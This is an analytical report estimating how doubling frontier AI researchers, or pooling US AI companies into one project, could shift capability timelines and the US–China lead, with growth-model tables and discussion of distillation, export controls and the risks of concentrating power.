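Very little of what either country has announced meets this definition of mobilization. Genesis supports hundreds of research teams, but most study other subjects. The Tech Force and the talent reserve serve the government, and AI+ serves the economy. Chinese universities are adding the most people, but the share who will work on frontier models is unknown and probably small.

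Anthropic added more than 4,000 employees in the 21 months to September 2026, over four times the planned size of the Tech Force. Many of them sell or support its products, and some came from rivals. Still, its ordinary hiring may have brought more people into frontier research than all the American programmes combined.

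## How far could a national surge change the dates and the lead?

No government has yet tried a large surge of frontier researchers, so estimates of its effect have to come from the growth formula. Suppose a country doubles its frontier researchers, its supply of chips keeps growing as planned, and its companies would otherwise have reached some capability in 24 months. Suppose also that λ, which measures how strongly the pace of discovery responds to research effort, is 0.5, and that people have a weight in that effort of 0.55, Greenblatt's central guess. The pace then rises by a factor of 2^(0.55 × 0.5), or 1.21.

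At that pace, 24 months of work takes about 20 months. But recruits have to learn the job. If they contribute nothing for the first six months, the country does six months of work at the old pace and the remaining 18 months of work in about 15, so it needs about 21 months in total.

| Scenario | Pace | Months needed | Months needed if recruits take six months to become useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 1.21 times | 19.8 | 20.9 |
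| Recruits half as productive as existing staff | 1.12 times | 21.5 | 22.1 |
| Weight on people of 0.3 | 1.11 times | 21.6 | 22.2 |
| Weight on people of 0.7 | 1.27 times | 18.8 | 20.1 |
| λ of 0.75 | 1.33 times | 18.0 | 19.5 |
| λ of 1 | 1.46 times | 16.4 | 18.3 |
| Experimental compute doubles too | 1.41 times | 17.0 | 18.0 |

Doubling experimental compute as well saves about three more months. It could save more, because the table's figures are calculated as if duplicated work reduces the gains from extra compute as much as the gains from extra people. If it reduces only the gains from extra people, the pace rises 1.65 times and the country needs about 14.5 months.

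The table treats all progress as the result of research, but models also improve because companies train them with more compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3-fold a year and training compute 4-fold to 5-fold. If the two matter equally, algorithms account for 41% to 44% of the combined growth. The surge then speeds up overall progress by about 9%, and the country reaches its goal in 22 months. Greenblatt's split, which attributes two thirds of progress to algorithms, gives 21 months. With the six-month delay for recruits, the surge saves about a month and a half to two months.

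### Why the gain has a limit

Those figures also assume that the higher pace lasts. It would fade, because a surge happens once while research effort keeps growing anyway.

Suppose effort grows exponentially at a rate g, so that after t years it is e^(gt) times its starting level. Doubling the number of people multiplies effort by 2^0.55, or 1.46. Ordinary growth would have produced the same increase after

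(0.55 × ln 2) / g years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If effort grows 2.5-fold a year, g is ln 2.5, or 0.92, and the answer is 0.42 years, about five months. After the surge, the country always has the research effort that it would otherwise have had five months later. Its knowledge can therefore never get more than five months ahead of the old path.

The gain starts at zero and approaches that limit slowly. λ affects how soon the gain arrives, but it does not affect the limit because it weakens the surge and ordinary growth equally. With a λ of 0.5 and steady growth beforehand, the surge saves 1.7 months on a capability that was one year away, 2.9 months on one two years away, and 4.1 months on one four years away. The 24 months of work in the central case therefore takes about 21 months instead of 20, even if recruits are useful immediately.

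The table gives the limit for other growth rates.

| Yearly growth in research effort | Weight on people of 0.3 | Weight of 0.55 | Weight of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 5.3 months | 9.7 months | 12.4 months |
| 2.5 times | 2.7 months | 5.0 months | 6.4 months |
| 3 times | 2.3 months | 4.2 months | 5.3 months |
| 10 times | 1.1 months | 2.0 months | 2.5 months |

Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort triples each year, which limits the gain from a surge to about four months. That limit would be higher if other inputs grew more slowly. Kwa calculates that tripling compute each year would by itself raise research input about 1.6-fold a year, and at that rate a surge could gain almost ten months.

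Compute may not keep growing so quickly, either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will use about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry produces chips. A surge of researchers would then gain more time than it would today. But if AI agents make research effort grow tenfold a year, a surge would gain only two months.

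This calculation is an illustration rather than a forecast. It assumes that:

- the recruits would not otherwise have worked on frontier AI, and are as able as the existing staff;
- the government pays for them without cutting spending on compute or driving up pay;
- people and compute combine with a σ of 1 and fixed weights;
- research effort and algorithmic efficiency were growing steadily before the surge, and φ is below 1;
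- the country keeps twice as many researchers as it would otherwise have had;
- other countries neither copy its discoveries nor react.

The first two assumptions make a surge look better than it probably would be. The last assumption has little effect on how soon the country reaches a capability, but a large effect on its lead.

### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. American companies built every model at the frontier during that time. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best downloadable models, a group that Chinese companies lead, had been four months behind the best closed models since January.

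That four-month gap may understate how far the followers had to go to catch up. It measures the time since a closed model first reached the same score, and the frontier had risen quickly since then. The average difference in scores was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which would take about seven months to close at the usual 14 points a year.

Other estimates give the gap as a percentage. According to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3% in October. Converting a percentage gap in test scores into months requires knowing how fast the scores rise, and the gap shrinks automatically as the best models approach a test's maximum.

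The latest news suggests that the gap between American and Chinese models may widen again. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, November 2026) reported that new American rules were restricting Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, that OpenAI and Anthropic were making their models harder to copy, and that Z.ai had delayed GLM-5.5. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap at up to nine months. A lead of four to nine months is consistent with most of this evidence.

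A country can lead in compute as well as in the quality of its best models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. They didn't on Epoch AI's index, where the best Chinese model scored about 145 in December 2025 and the best American one scored 154. But RAND's main argument, that America's larger stock of chips matters more than the gap between models, still applies. If both countries had equally good models, the one with seven times as much compute could run about seven times as many AI workers.

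A five-month gain could almost double the seven-month American lead, or bring China within two months of the frontier. China would gain less from adding people, because it has much less compute per researcher. With the earlier assumptions about that shortage and a σ of 0.5, doubling researchers would move the United States forward by at most four months and China by at most one. Doubling its compute would move China forward by up to seven months. These limits assume that effort grows 2.5-fold a year in both countries and that neither country's balance of people and chips changes in other ways.

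### How a rival shares the gain

An American surge would lengthen the lead only by the part of the gain that China didn't share. In the December post *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into two parts. One comes from China's own compute, talent and data. The other comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, copied model outputs, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models in research. They consider what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down, but the division also matters if those companies speed up. If 60% of an American gain reached China, a five-month gain would add only two months to the lead.

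Published methods spread fastest, because rivals can read a paper as soon as it appears. Rivals can also study the design of downloadable models and build on them. Researchers who change employers bring knowledge that companies seldom publish, including which experiments failed.

A rival can also learn from a closed model through distillation. Engineers send the stronger model many questions, collect its answers and train their own model to produce similar ones. They don't need access to the stronger model's internal values or training software. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents, and found Chinese organizations using increasingly sophisticated forms of distillation, partly to make up for their limited access to chips (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

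Following can take much less compute than leading. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 16 times as much training compute as Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released three months later. GPT-5 scored 150 on the capabilities index and Kimi 145. The compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and nobody knows how much of Kimi's efficiency came from copying and how much from Moonshot's own ideas. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Those companies could not have stayed within months of the frontier if they had needed to repeat every American experiment.

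A rival can also start its own surge. In the central case, the first country is only about two months ahead of its old path after a year, even if its recruits are useful from the start. A rival that notices the hiring and responds within that year therefore loses little ground. China would gain most by adding chips rather than researchers, so American export controls may do more than extra hiring to preserve the gain from an American surge.

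### When a lead could last

Secrecy helps a country keep its gain, but AI companies find it harder than weapons laboratories do because they sell access to their models, and every customer can collect a model's answers. A company can block accounts that seem to be copying its model, and the delay to GLM-5.5 suggests that this has some effect. The company could also reserve its best model for its own researchers, which would prevent distillation altogether but give up revenue that pays for chips.

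A shortage of compute can stop a rival from using a method it already understands, because even a cheaper copy needs chips for training and for serving customers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. Although this is one company's forecast of an extreme case, it suggests that compute could affect the lead more than any plausible hiring programme.

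AI that speeds up its own development could make even a short lead more valuable. A seven-month lead is worth about 8 index points at the recent average pace, but would be worth about 25 if progress became three times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill could then become large differences in capability and power. They cite an August 2025 survey in which experts and experienced forecasters gave an 8% to 20% chance that the growth of effective compute (training compute combined with algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Those forecasts predate the speedup of 2026, so they may be too low.

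The follower might speed up too. If the leader sells its models, the follower's researchers can use them, and the lead may stay at seven months even as the capability gap grows. The lead in months would grow only if the leader kept its best systems to itself or the follower lacked the chips to run enough of them. In that case, a surge just before the acceleration could matter much more than the five-month limit suggests, because the formula assumes steady growth.

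### One project or several?

A government could also merge its leading companies into one project. *Situational Awareness* predicted that by 2026 or 2027 the US government would be asking whether it needed a Manhattan Project for AI. Such a project would pool the companies' chips and might also add money and people, and each of these has a separate effect.

The best-known estimate concerns chips and money. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, imagined the United States merging its private AI resources and spending $244 billion a year. That is 0.8% of its GDP, the share that went to all of NASA's work at the peak of Apollo. They assumed that a fifth of the money would go to costs other than hardware, that chip performance per dollar would improve by 30% a year, and that the project would use three years' worth of chips for 100 days. It could then complete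 a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, which is 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's run and about two years ahead of the trend.

The run would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the government could supply it, because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the government could give the project priority. They were less sure about the timing, because methods must first be tested at intermediate sizes, and more money can't remove all of that delay. A war over Taiwan could also cut off the supply of chips.

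The spending part of this estimate is out of date, because the AI industry already invests about four times as much, but pooling would still bring a gain. Berg and Ho calculated that merging existing resources would give one project four to five times as much compute as the largest company had, which would bring larger training runs forward by about a year. At the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, the five richest developers had chips equivalent to roughly 6 million H100s, compared with 1.7 million for OpenAI, so the gain from merging would have been slightly smaller, at three to four times OpenAI's compute.

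A year's progress in the size of training runs is worth about four months of progress in capability on Greenblatt's split, and about seven on the growth rates from Cunningham and colleagues. By the same two methods, the five-month limit on the gain from doubling researchers is worth two to three months of capability. Pooling compute therefore looks more valuable than doubling the number of researchers, and it requires no recruits.

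Pooling has drawbacks that those figures don't include. Much of the companies' compute serves customers, who would lose access if the project used it all for research. A merged project would also test fewer ideas in large experiments. If it had 3.5 times as much compute as the largest company, and each near-frontier experiment also became 3.5 times as big, it could run only as many of them as that company did before. Some of the lost experiments would have been duplicates, but others would have tested different ideas.

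Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers the wider arguments for a single project. It would end the race between Western companies, which might otherwise neglect safety to stay ahead. It would have fewer security systems to defend and more government help defending them. If pooling compute lengthened the American lead, the United States could also slow down when the most dangerous systems were close and still be ahead.

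Forethought nevertheless thinks centralization would probably do more harm than good, but is very uncertain. Bureaucracy and the loss of competition could cancel some of the gain from pooling. China might merge its own companies, try harder to steal the project's models, or blockade Taiwan to slow the United States down. Forethought therefore doubts that a merger would make the United States much more likely to develop AGI first.

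Its main objection is that the project would concentrate power. With no competing Western project, fewer people would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and a small group could use the most advanced systems to seize control of the government. The project would also have less reason to sell its best models. Laws could require it to share access and submit to oversight, but a government can repeal them more easily than it can recreate competing companies.

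Forethought says it could be wrong if China lacked the compute to respond. The restrictions of November 2026 make such a shortage more plausible than it was in 2024. Forethought also suggests a compromise that would keep much of the gain from pooling. A central project could do only the initial training and the safety tests, then share its models with several companies that would develop and sell them.
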